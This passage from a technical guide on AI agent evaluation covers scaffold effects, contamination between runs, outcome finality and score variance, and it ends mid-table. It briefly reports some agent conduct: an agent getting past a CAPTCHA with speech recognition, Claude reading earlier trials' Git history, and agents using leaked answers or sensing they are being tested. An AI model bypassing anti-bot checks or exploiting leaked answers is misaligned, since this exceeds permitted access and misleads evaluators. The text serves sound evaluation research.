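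The scaffold had more effect on token use, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Switching from mini-swe-agent to Pi could therefore halve its token use per solved task and lower its score by only 1.5 points. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds, so switching would save almost nothing.

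Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about success rates. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, another command-line benchmark.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, success (%) | MiniMax M2.5, success (%) | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,142 | 36,950 |
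| OpenHands | 50 | 46 | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points, so the effect could still be substantial. For four of the six combinations, the published count of solved tasks is one or two lower than the success rate implies, and the largest gap based on the counts is 10 points.

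The fortyfold difference in tokens is doubtful. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds report tokens differently, but argue that the ratio holds because it is based on totals. Goose's total looks too low. With Qwen, it comes to roughly 13,000 tokens per run over an average of 18 turns, or little more than 700 tokens per turn. A scaffold that sends the model its instructions, tool descriptions and history every turn would normally need far more, so Goose's count is probably incomplete. OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens in the same way as each other, and their token use differs 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax, close to the doubling that Dan and colleagues found for Kimi K3.

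### Why the results differ

The small percentages in Dan and colleagues' analysis make the scaffold's effect look smaller than it is, because they describe single runs that either pass or fail. Suppose one scaffold succeeds in 50% of runs and another in 60%. Each is 5 points from the 55% average, so the variance between them is 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The scaffold therefore explains only about 1% of the variance, even though a 10-point gap would change the order of most leaderboards.

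The same conversion applies to the real figures. The scaffold's 0.29% corresponds to average scores ranging from 92.2% in Pi to 95.2% in OpenCode, and the model's 2.65% to averages ranging from 88.5% for Inkling to 97.1% for Kimi K3. In points, the range across models was about three times the range across scaffolds in this comparison, a much smaller contrast than the ninefold ratio between 2.65% and 0.29%.

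Task difficulty also limits how much a scaffold can matter. A model that already solves 97% of the tasks can gain at most 3 points from a better scaffold. Kimi K3 appears in both studies, and its scores varied by 1.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and by 17.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4, where its best score was 28.6%. The two studies share only one scaffold, Pi, so some of this difference may come from the other scaffolds. But in Dan and colleagues' comparison, the weakest model, Inkling, also had the widest range, at 7.5 points.

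A scaffold can also change every score without changing the ranking, or change the ranking without much effect on the average. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate these possibilities. They analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had grown to 54 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and calculated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models:

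agreement = (M + T/n) ÷ (M + T/n + S + R/n)

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. S is the variance of the advantages that particular models get from particular scaffolds. T is the variance of the advantages that models have on particular tasks, R is the remaining variation, and n is the number of tasks. With many tasks, the formula reduces to M ÷ (M + S). If M is 4 and S is 1, agreement is 0.8, and if M is 1 and S is 4, it is 0.2. The formula leaves out any effect of a scaffold that raises every model equally, because that effect doesn't change the order.

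Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Switching scaffolds would probably change the ranking of the models a great deal on Online Mind2Web. On CORE-Bench Hard, most of the ranking would stay the same, even though Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold usually scored higher. The evidence for Online Mind2Web is thin, since the leaderboard had only two scaffolds for it and the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. CORE-Bench Hard had three scaffolds, and its interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947.

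These results also explain why a leaderboard can reliably rank combinations of model and scaffold but not the models themselves. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the combinations, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they used the same data to rank the models alone, it fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding tasks would not help much, because more tasks measure the same scaffold-specific advantages more precisely. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153.

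Two scaffolds with the same average can also solve different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific differences between scaffolds are larger than those between models. In a possible example from Vats and Golev, OpenHands and OpenCode had equal success rates overall, but on tasks that asked for a new program, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts and OpenCode in 38%. Each figure comes from only 16 attempts, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

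Some reported scaffold effects may be mostly chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, with 15 tasks per combination. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

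But 0.267 is only four tasks out of 15. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each task, its scores on two runs would differ by four or more tasks about one time in five. The researchers made many such comparisons and reported the largest. They acknowledge that noise from single runs is about as large as the spread between scaffolds, and none of their tests was statistically significant. In their data, the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%, the opposite order to Dan and colleagues' result, but with so few tasks neither percentage is very reliable.

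Whether the scaffold matters more than the model depends on how different the chosen models and scaffolds are, how much room the tasks leave for scores to differ, and whether the question is about average scores or rankings. Still, the effects on SWE-bench Verified Mini and Terminal-Bench 4 are too large to dismiss as noise, and an evaluator can't know in advance that a new benchmark will behave like SWE-Bench Pro V2.

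### Whether a common loop is fair

The main objection to a common loop is that it favours models trained with a similar one. A model that learned to edit files with one command may make mistakes with another, and the evaluator will record those mistakes as a lack of ability.

Several results fit this objection. In the 66-configuration study, Kimi K3 repeatedly called OpenHands' editing tool without a required argument. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and it ended 48 Kimi runs for this reason. The same model avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Training that suited Claude and OpenAI models to different interfaces would also explain the split between them on Online Mind2Web, though other explanations are possible.

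The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Polar, a system for training models inside existing scaffolds. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues, the same model gained only 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, but 22.6 points from training in Codex. The model was probably already well adapted to Qwen Code and much less so to Codex. A cleaner test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would train two copies of one model on different formats and run both copies in both scaffolds.

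Older models without training in tool calls had mixed results. Llama-2-70B had to produce UniACE's structured calls by following the prompt alone. Compared with the original scaffolds, its score fell on three of the six parts of AgentBench, a broad set of agent tasks, and rose on the other three. It went from 19.0% to 0 in web browsing and from 5.6% to 54.9% in web shopping. An unfamiliar format alone should have lowered the scores everywhere, so the original scaffolds evidently had problems of their own.

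In the 66-configuration study, the developer's own scaffold gave a model its highest score in only two of six comparisons. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best scaffold for Astra, and trailed the best one by 2.2 to 4.8 points. If training gave models a large advantage in their developers' scaffolds, those scaffolds should usually come first. The evidence against such an advantage is weaker than it looks, though, because each developer's scaffold was compared with the best of four others. If all five were equally good, the developer's own would come first in about one in five comparisons, so two in six is slightly better than chance. The results do show that running each model in its developer's scaffold doesn't guarantee that every model performs at its best.

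Defenders of a common loop reply that testing each model in its developer's scaffold measures product engineering. One company may have a large team improving its scaffold, while another releases a good model and leaves the scaffold to others. That difference is relevant when comparing products but confounds a comparison of models. For example, the speed advantage that Buchanan and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 in Codex reflects Codex more than the model.

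Some models have no scaffold from their developer, so evaluators who use native scaffolds often end up with a mixture of native and other scaffolds. In their main test, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude models in Claude Code, most GPT models in Codex, and the other models in mini-swe-agent. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in Codex, and Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in mini-swe-agent. Dan and colleagues properly label these as results for whole systems, since ranking the two models by these scores would also compare their scaffolds.

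A common loop can also be unfair by doing so much of the task that it hides differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The benchmark's usual scaffold retried failed requests, went through all the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the records itself. On one task, seven models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 submitted the same data and all received full marks. When the team made the models do these steps themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two models scored 0.

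A common loop can also leave too much to the model. In the second setup, the model also had to write out the entire cleaned set of records, and some low scores reflected trouble with that task rather than poor decisions about faults and duplicates. The evaluator has to specify which decisions the benchmark is meant to test. A good common loop should leave those decisions to the model and take over routine work that isn't part of the test.

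A higher score in one scaffold may also come from behaviour that a user would not want. On one task in the 66-configuration study, Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out. In three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of these scaffolds ended the run there, and the run scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted Astra to continue, and Astra then used speech-recognition software to pass the audio version of the check and complete the task. The scores differed because the scaffolds had different rules about when to continue, and many companies would prefer the agent that stopped.

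On balance, the objection is a good reason not to rely on a single common loop, but it doesn't justify replacing that loop with developers' own scaffolds. Developers' scaffolds remove some of the disadvantage of an unfamiliar format, but they also differ in engineering, and the effect of that difference is at least as hard to measure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also point out that any common loop contains design choices that suit some models better than others. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting each model make tool calls in the format its developer supports, while keeping the tools' functions, the limits and the stopping rule the same. The evaluator can then run the models in a second scaffold, built differently, to see how much of the problem remains.

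### A rule for choosing

To support a claim about products, evaluators should run each model in its developer's scaffold, keep everything else the same, and report the cost beside every score. If a developer provides no scaffold, they should pair the model with one that a customer might use and describe the result as a score for that pair.

To test a claim about models, evaluators should start with a common loop that none of the competing developers built. Before the main test, they should read a few runs by each model and look for tool calls that the scaffold could not use, commands that never returned and runs that stopped while the model was still working. They should fix these faults for all the models. They should then run at least the leading models in a second scaffold with different tools and error handling, because two versions of the same minimal loop would be too likely to give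 the same results.

The second scaffold need not double the budget. Hardy and colleagues' method gives the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/n + S/k + R/(n × k))

where k is the number of scaffolds and the other letters have the same meaning as before. Suppose M is 1, T is 2, S is 0.5 and R is 3.3. With 100 tasks in one scaffold, reliability is about 0.64. With 50 tasks in each of two scaffolds, the number of runs is the same and reliability rises to about 0.76. These values are invented, and if S were close to zero the extra scaffold would be a waste. An evaluator can estimate S from a small trial before deciding.

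An organisation choosing what to deploy should test each of its two or three most promising models with each of the two or three scaffolds it could realistically use, on its own tasks. It should compare success rates and cost per solved task, taking token counts from the model provider's bills because the scaffolds' own counters may not be comparable. The best model and the best scaffold, chosen separately, may not make the best pair. In the 66-configuration study, Claude got its highest score on Terminal-Bench 4 with OpenHands, while Astra got its lowest with the same scaffold.

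If the models rank in the same order in both scaffolds, and the gaps between their scores are larger than the variation between repeated runs, the evaluator can claim that one model is better than another in scaffolds of this kind. If the order changes, the evaluator should publish a separate ranking for each scaffold and not name an overall winner.

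## Checking that runs are finished and separate

When evaluators compare agents, they count each run as one completed observation, unaffected by the others. Starting every run from the same image doesn't guarantee that a run has finished or that it is independent of the others. On the date task, an agent could start a script in the background and submit while the script is still editing files, so the evaluator would grade the repository before the edits are done. The agent could also leave its repair in a package cache that the next run uses. These faults don't normally produce error messages, so the evaluator has to check for both.

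### What can outlast a run

The table lists what can remain after a run, with a test for each case. Most of the tests use two short scripts in place of agents. The first leaves something behind, and the second starts after the reset and looks for it.

| What survives | How a later run could meet it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Files, including shell and repository history | The next workspace connects to the same folder, or the reset restores only the project's files | Compare the names and hashes of all files after a reset with those in a fresh workspace |
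| Background processes | A program left running edits a file, occupies a network port or uses up memory | Start a program that rewrites a file every few seconds, reset, and see whether the file returns |
| Caches | An installer or proxy supplies a copy that an earlier agent fetched or altered | Put a harmlessly altered package in the cache, then install that package in a new run |
| Database rows | An order or comment from one task turns up in another task's search results | Export the database before the run and after the reset, and compare the two |
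| Accounts and credentials | A login session, access token or newly created user still works | Create an account and a token in one run and try both in the next |
| Agent memory | The scaffold loads notes or old conversations from a home directory or a company's servers | Give the agent a random word to remember, reset, and ask for it in a new run |
| Shared services | Two runs use the same mail server, job queue or request quota | Schedule a delayed message in one run and watch the inbox in the next |
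| Public web pages | A search engine finds a post, an upload or a query from an earlier run | Search for distinctive phrases from earlier runs before each new round |

Several of these routes can exist on one machine. Ren, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repair faults in chip layouts. In *AgenticECO*, they warn that an agent working in a live engineering repository could find an earlier repair among the project's files, in local memory, in the shell history or in another agent's scratch folder. It would then appear to diagnose a fault when it had only looked up the answer.

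Some traces are slow or impossible to remove. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training agents on phones that take several minutes to reset completely. Between episodes, its environment therefore only returns to the home screen, so files and clipboard contents can carry over. No action on the phone can reliably undo a social media post. The project treats this leftover state as useful for training, but still resets the phones fully from time to time so that it doesn't make the tasks trivial. An evaluator could not count such episodes as separate runs.

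### Two conditions for counting a run

Casheekar and Tangirala's August 2026 paper sets out two conditions. The first, cross-unit separation, is the requirement mentioned earlier that no run affect another. A unit is whatever the evaluator counts as one observation, normally a run. The second, outcome finality, means that later events cannot change the result the score represents.

Suppose an agent handling customer requests asks a payment service for a refund. The service replies "accepted" and pays the money 30 seconds later. If the evaluator grades the run immediately, the database shows no refund and the run counts as a failure. Waiting a minute gives the correct result, but the refund is still in the database when the next run starts. Giving each run its own database keeps the refund out of the next run, but doesn't show whether the payment went through. The evaluator therefore needs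 separate evidence that the run has finished and that it can't affect the next one, and a general assurance that the environment "was cleaned up" isn't enough for either.

Whether a run is finished also depends on what the score is meant to measure. An evaluator who checks the database when the agent stops can tell whether the service has accepted a refund request, but not whether the refund will arrive within 24 hours or at all. A limit of 30 actions is part of the outcome if the score measures success within 30 actions. But if the limit only marks the point where the evaluator stopped watching, work that the agent had already started may still finish and change the result.

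Casheekar and Tangirala propose that an evaluator record a final success or failure only after dealing with every effect that could still change it. The evaluator can block each effect, follow it to its end, or show that the result would be the same whatever the effect does. Otherwise the run is unresolved. The rest of the environment can keep changing, as long as the changes cannot affect the claimed outcome.

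### The replay experiment

Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both faults with a script instead of a model. The script repeated a fixed set of tool calls built from the tasks and tools of AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist malicious instructions. The calls asked a small local service to write a value. The service acknowledged each request and applied the write after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Each way of scoring had 200 trials, 50 at each delay.

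| When the evaluator scores the run | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| As soon as the service acknowledges the request | 50 |
| After the write has finished | 200 |
| After cancelling any pending write and confirming the cancellation | 50 |

The agent's actions were the same throughout. Immediate scoring missed all 150 delayed writes, which would all have succeeded. Cancellation also counted 50 successes, but those results were final because the cancelled writes could no longer happen. Cancelling is therefore a safe way to settle a result, but it turns slow successes into failures.

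The second part of the experiment used pairs of runs. Run A scheduled a write, and run B then started with fresh task files and its own initial value in the service. B counted as a success if that value was still there when the evaluator scored B.

| Condition | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| Both runs share the service's stored values | 150 of 200 |
| Each run has its own namespace | 0 of 200 |
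| Verified reset between the runs | 0 of 200 |
| A writes nothing | 0 of 200 |
| B runs before A | 0 of 200 |

With shared values, A changed B's result at every delay above zero. At zero delay, A's write finished before B's setup replaced it, so the fault happened not to appear. The verified reset worked because it waited for A's write to finish, restored the value and then checked it. If the reset had run immediately after A stopped, A's late write could have overwritten the restored value.

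As Casheekar and Tangirala state explicitly, the result of 150 out of 200 doesn't measure how often runs contaminate one another in real benchmarks. Three of the four delays were above zero, and all three caused the fault, so the rate had to be 75%. With ten delays, nine of them above zero, the same service would have produced 90%. Repeating each trial confirmed that the timing was stable, but the trials weren't a sample of real benchmark runs. The experiment does show that a delayed write can change both a run's own score and the next run's, and that namespaces and verified resets prevent this in the service tested. In a real service, runs with separate namespaces may still share caches, queues or quotas.

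### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala then read the public papers and documentation of ten agent benchmarks to see whether a reader could judge if the two conditions were met. They counted a rule as explicit only if a public source stated both the rule and the resources it covered.

| What the sources document | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
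| Resetting state, or keeping it on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling of unfinished work | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the benchmarks document how they reset, but none fully specifies what happens to work still running when the agent stops. RE-Bench, for example, lets agents run long computations in the background, and its sources don't cover what happens to those processes when time runs out. SWE-bench documents a timeout and a cleanup option, so it received partial credit. The issue doesn't arise for τ-bench and ToolSandbox, because their tools are ordinary Python functions that finish changing the records before the agent continues.

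The three benchmarks with explicit evidence for separate runs are SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentCanary. For τ-bench, the main evidence is the reloading of its records. Its metric also assumes independent trials, but this doesn't show that the trials are independent. For OSWorld, the sources describe how the harness restores the virtual machine but not what happens to services outside it.

Casheekar and Tangirala selected the ten benchmarks to cover different kinds of lasting effect, and one person did all the coding. The counts describe documentation available on 15 August 2026, which may differ from what the benchmarks do. A benchmark may stop every process before grading without publishing a rule about it, or may have a bug despite publishing a good rule.

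### Cases from real tests

Real evaluations have had contamination too, although the published accounts don't show how common it is. In the case mentioned earlier, Claude read the Git history of previous trials in Anthropic's internal tests. This could give a later run an advantage that the first one lacked, whereas every run had the same chance to find the leaked fixes in SWE-bench. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were affected or how much the score changed.

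Anthropic found a less obvious way for information to pass between runs in its tests on BrowseComp. Some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page for each search, with the query in the page's address. Agents searched for the same puzzles in run after run, and their queries became public pages that later agents could find. One agent worked out that other agents had searched for its puzzle and that the pages were not real matches.

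Even if these pages contain no answer, a query can reveal how an earlier agent divided up the question or which candidate it suspected. A later agent might adopt a good guess, waste time on a bad one or conclude that somebody is testing it, so the traces could raise or lower scores. They also build up, so a model tested in December may meet more of them than one tested in January, and resetting the workspace does not remove them. Blocking a list of addresses was not enough in Anthropic's tests, because other sites create similar pages.

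Agents in AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, as already mentioned, also found and used material that an earlier run had left online.

### How contamination changes a score

Contamination affects measures of consistency even more than it affects averages. One such measure, pass^3, is the chance that three independent runs of a task all succeed. If each run has a 60% chance of succeeding, pass^3 is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

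Now suppose each success leaves something behind that raises the next run's chance of success to 90%, while a run after a failure still has a 60% chance. The second run then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, and the third with probability 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.6 = 0.834.

| | First run (%) | Second run (%) | Third run (%) | Mean (%) | All three succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
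| Independent runs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 21.6 |
| Each success helps the next run | 60 | 78 | 83.4 | 73.8 | 48.6 |

The mean rises by 13.8 points, and the share of series with three successes more than doubles. That share no longer estimates pass^3. A company that relied on it would expect three fresh attempts to all succeed about half the time, when the true figure is about one in five.

Rising success from the first run to the third is a useful warning sign of contamination, but detecting it takes many series of runs. With 20 series, the 95% margin on the gap between the first and third runs is about ±25 points, which is wider than the 23.4-point gap itself. With 50 series, it is about ±16 points. High consistency alone is a poor sign of contamination, because differences in task difficulty can also produce it. If half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 30%, the mean is 60%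 and pass^3 is 37.8% even when the runs are fully separate.

Leftovers can also lower scores. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started agents from work that a predecessor had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. The agents received the original request but were not told about the earlier attempt. The table shows the results on tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding jobs.

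| Model | Success from a clean start (%) | Success from a predecessor's failed work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 |

Every model did worse from the inherited work than from a clean start, and the ranking changed. GLM led Qwen by 17.8 points from a clean start but trailed it by 15.2 points from the inherited work. The agents usually accepted the inherited work. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the start, although the model could pass most of them from a clean start. In one run, Gemini inspected the inherited changes, ran the visible tests and submitted after 43 steps without editing any files.

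Li and colleagues kept only failed attempts, so the drops of 20.6 to 53.5 points don't show how much a forgotten reset would change scores on average. A forgotten reset would also leave some correct solutions behind. If the date task's reset failed, a working repair would help the next agent, and a plausible but broken one would probably hurt it. The two effects could roughly cancel out, so an unchanged average doesn't prove that runs are separate.

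### How to check

The evaluator can do the least resource-intensive checks with scripts before running any model. The first check is whether a reset returns a workspace to its fresh state. The evaluator starts by listing the state of two fresh workspaces and comparing them to see which differences are normal, such as timestamps and random identifiers. Each list should cover file hashes, running processes, open ports, database contents, user accounts and scheduled jobs. A script then deliberately changes many of these things in a workspace, and the evaluator resets it and looks for any other differences from a fresh one. This check can only find changes in places that the evaluator thought to list.

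An evaluator can test the routes directly by planting markers. A script writes a different random string to every place an agent could change, such as the temporary folder, the shell history, the package cache, the database and the agent's saved memory. After the reset, a second script searches for the strings, and any match identifies the open route. The first script should write one marker a few minutes after the run ends, to catch the kind of delayed write used in the replay. The evaluator should plant markers only in services they control, because a marker on the public web would also become a leftover.

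Ren and colleagues search for real leftovers instead of planted ones. Before a run, they scan everything the agent will be able to see for forbidden material, including readable text inside binary files. After the run, they scan what the model read, its tool calls and their outputs, and the messages between agents. If they find forbidden material or a mismatched file hash, the run is invalid regardless of its result. A pilot run passed the first scan, which covered 55 files, but they don't use it as evidence of performance because they skipped the formal check afterwards.

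Changing the order of tasks can expose connections between them that nobody thought to look for. Software testers treat a result that depends on test order as a sign of shared state, and in the replay, running B before A removed the fault. An agent's results also vary by chance, so a single reversal is weak evidence. It is better to run the tasks in several random orders and compare each task's success rate early and late in the series. Running the different orders over the same hours keeps slow servers from producing a similar pattern.

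The most direct check with real agents is to run the same tasks in series on one machine and separately, each on a new machine. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison, deliberately letting agents keep their conversation and home directory between tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, an agent handled up to 40 tasks from one project in a single session, and the harness restored the right version of the repository before each task. Each model attempted all 420 tasks three times in each condition.

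| Model | Mean, isolated (%) | Mean, in series (%) | pass^3, isolated (%) | pass^3, in series (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |

GPT-5.4's mean fell by only 0.2 points, but its pass^3 fell by 7.6 points. The pass^3 figures are valid because each of the three sessions started separately from a clean state. The mean can stay the same while consistency falls if success becomes more evenly spread across tasks. For example, two tasks with success rates of 100% and 40% have a mean of 70% and a pass^3 of 53.2%. If both rates become 70%, the mean is unchanged but pass^3 drops to 34.3%.

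The agents' effort changed even more clearly. All three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens when they worked in series, and on GAIA2, a benchmark for personal assistants, the drop began with the second task. Evaluators making this comparison should therefore look at consistency and token use as well as the average score. Accidental contamination may be harder to see, though, because a stray file connects runs much less strongly than a retained conversation does.

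To check finality, the evaluator needs a list of operations that were still open when the agent stopped. An ordinary log may show that the agent requested a refund without showing whether it arrived. Casheekar and Tangirala propose what they call an open-effects record, with one entry for each operation or resource that may still matter. An entry for the refund might look like this, with invented values:

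| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 14, refund request |
| Action that started it | Step 9, at 14:02:11 |
| System and identifier | Payment service, job 8831 |
| Status when the agent stopped | Pending |
| Possible later states | Paid or rejected |
| Route to other runs | Customer balance in the shared database |
| Latest check | Paid, according to the service's log at 14:03:40 |
| Treatment | Success; database reloaded and checked before run 15 |

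The software that passes on the agent's tool calls can fill in most of these fields, and the agent can report other operations. Both may miss a program started from the shell, so an empty record doesn't show that every operation has finished. The evaluator should also check the machine's process list before grading.

### What to do when a check fails

If a check finds an open route before the main test, the evaluator should close it and repeat the check. If the evaluator finds the problem afterwards, they should repeat every run that the leftover material could have affected, using clean workspaces. Repeating only the successful runs would bias the score downwards, because failures caused by the leftover material would stay in the average.

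Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of repair can affect a score. The problem there was unintended routes to answers on BrowseComp rather than traces of earlier runs, but the same repairs apply to both. In the best single-agent result, improved detection flagged three suspect solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent test, the detection flagged 11 solutions, and Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9% and penalised the agents for eight questions they could answer without the leaks.

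When the evaluator can't repeat the runs, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend either modelling the connection between them statistically or counting each connected group as one observation. Grouping gives a more accurate margin of error but doesn't remove the contamination. If 60 runs turn out to be 20 series of three like those in the earlier calculation, the evaluator has 20 observations instead of 60, and the expected mean is still 73.8%. If the first run in each series started clean, those 20 runs give an unbiased but less precise estimate of the true 60%.

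When some runs are unresolved, the evaluator can report a range. If 55 of 100 runs succeeded, 40 failed and 5 are unresolved, the final score will be between 55% and 60%. Leaving chance aside, a competitor that scored 50% on the same tasks is behind anywhere in that range, but one that scored 58% could be ahead or behind.

### When memory across tasks is being tested

Some evaluators want tasks to affect one another, because many coding assistants and personal agents keep files, notes and conversations from one job to the next, and a buyer may want to know whether this helps. Each series of tasks then counts as one observation, so every series should start from the same clean state, and pass^k should count repeated series rather than successive tasks within one series.

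Froger and colleagues had to choose their tasks carefully. On GAIA2, changes to the simulated phone's messages, calendar and contacts also carried over, so one task could make a later one impossible. Of the 160 tasks in the part of the benchmark that requires such changes, the team could put only 95 into orders in which correct solutions never conflicted. It let agents' mistakes carry over, since coping with them is part of an agent's job, but replayed infrastructure failures so that a crashed machine would not affect later tasks. For the results in series, it calculated margins of error by resampling whole series. The 420 SWE-bench Pro tasks form only 11 series, so the margins for that benchmark are based on just 11 independent units.

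Tests of this kind can find faults that isolated runs would miss. In one GAIA2 series, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script was reused in later tasks with its hidden limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts assumed a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose scripts checked that they had every record. Froger and colleagues pooled models and tasks without adjustment, so differences among them may explain some of the gap.

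To attribute a gain to persistence, an evaluator needs a matched comparison without it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives an agent a series of AI research tasks in one continuing session and workspace, then gives the same tasks to an agent that starts afresh each time, with the same model, environment, time budget and grading. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that carries over, so it can't separate the effect of what the agent learned from that of the files it left in the workspace.

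*MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, separates what an agent has retained from earlier tasks from what is left over in the game world. Its transfer tests start the world from a prescribed state and give the agent only the saved material that the rules allow. An agent that still has a pickaxe from the last task has less to do, whereas one that has to make a new pickaxe can benefit only from what it has retained about making one.

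The same design would work for a coding agent that keeps notes. The evaluator could run 20 different repairs in the date parser's repository under three conditions: a fresh workspace with no notes, a fresh workspace with the agent's own notes from earlier repairs, and one continuing workspace with the notes. The difference between the first two conditions measures the value of the notes, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of everything else that earlier repairs left behind. Each condition needs several series with the repairs in different orders, because a note written during the third repair can't help with the first two.

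## Telling a real difference from a difference in conditions

An agent's score changes from one pass through a benchmark to the next, even when every run starts clean, finishes, and does not affect any other run. An evaluator who finds one model ahead of another therefore has to rule out chance as well as a difference in conditions.

### Variation under fixed conditions

Tiny differences between runs can lead to the ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single passes, described earlier. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same, but at the 94th, the first run continued with a plan to "search for" the class and the second with a plan to "check" the source code. In the first run, the model went straight to one file and broke it by inserting the method in the wrong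 place. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

At a temperature of 0, repeated runs still diverged, but later. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding, the median first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. Scores did not become steadier, and the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B in one scaffold rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. DeepSWE-preview's score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the larger Devstral-2's hardly changed. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get repeatable scores may therefore be testing a weaker agent than the one people use.

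Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0, even where this does remove the randomness. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one-third to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question where that chance was above one-half right and every question where it was below one-half wrong, which raises the score to 75%.

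Results on a single task can vary far more than averages do. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of the same model from the same starting state scored between 0.000 and 0.679.

Tests with several agents can be even more erratic. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four agents with the same model run the four companies in a simulated supply chain. The main measure was the ratio of the swings in each company's orders to the swings in customer demand. In games with a fire at the supplier's plant, Amar ran GPT-6 Luna twice on the same three sequences of demand, and no request to the model failed in either round. On one sequence, the factory's ratio was 6.9 in the first round and 113.4 in the second.

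The fire's apparent effect also changed between rounds. In the first round, it appeared to make almost no difference to the factory's average swings, although failed requests had affected some of that round's games without a fire. In the second, it appeared to increase the swings about sixfold. Fixing the random seed kept the customers' demand the same but not the model's choices, and small early differences grew as orders passed along the chain. Amar concludes that three games per condition are far too few.

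### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt 500 tasks once, under the same run specification. A solves 310 (62%) and B solves 295 (59%). The standard error of a score, which measures its uncertainty due to chance, is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. It is about 2.2 points for each model. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.17² + 2.20²), or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would then run from −3.1 to 9.1 points.

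But A and B attempted the same tasks, and the evaluator can compare them task by task:

| | B solved | B failed |
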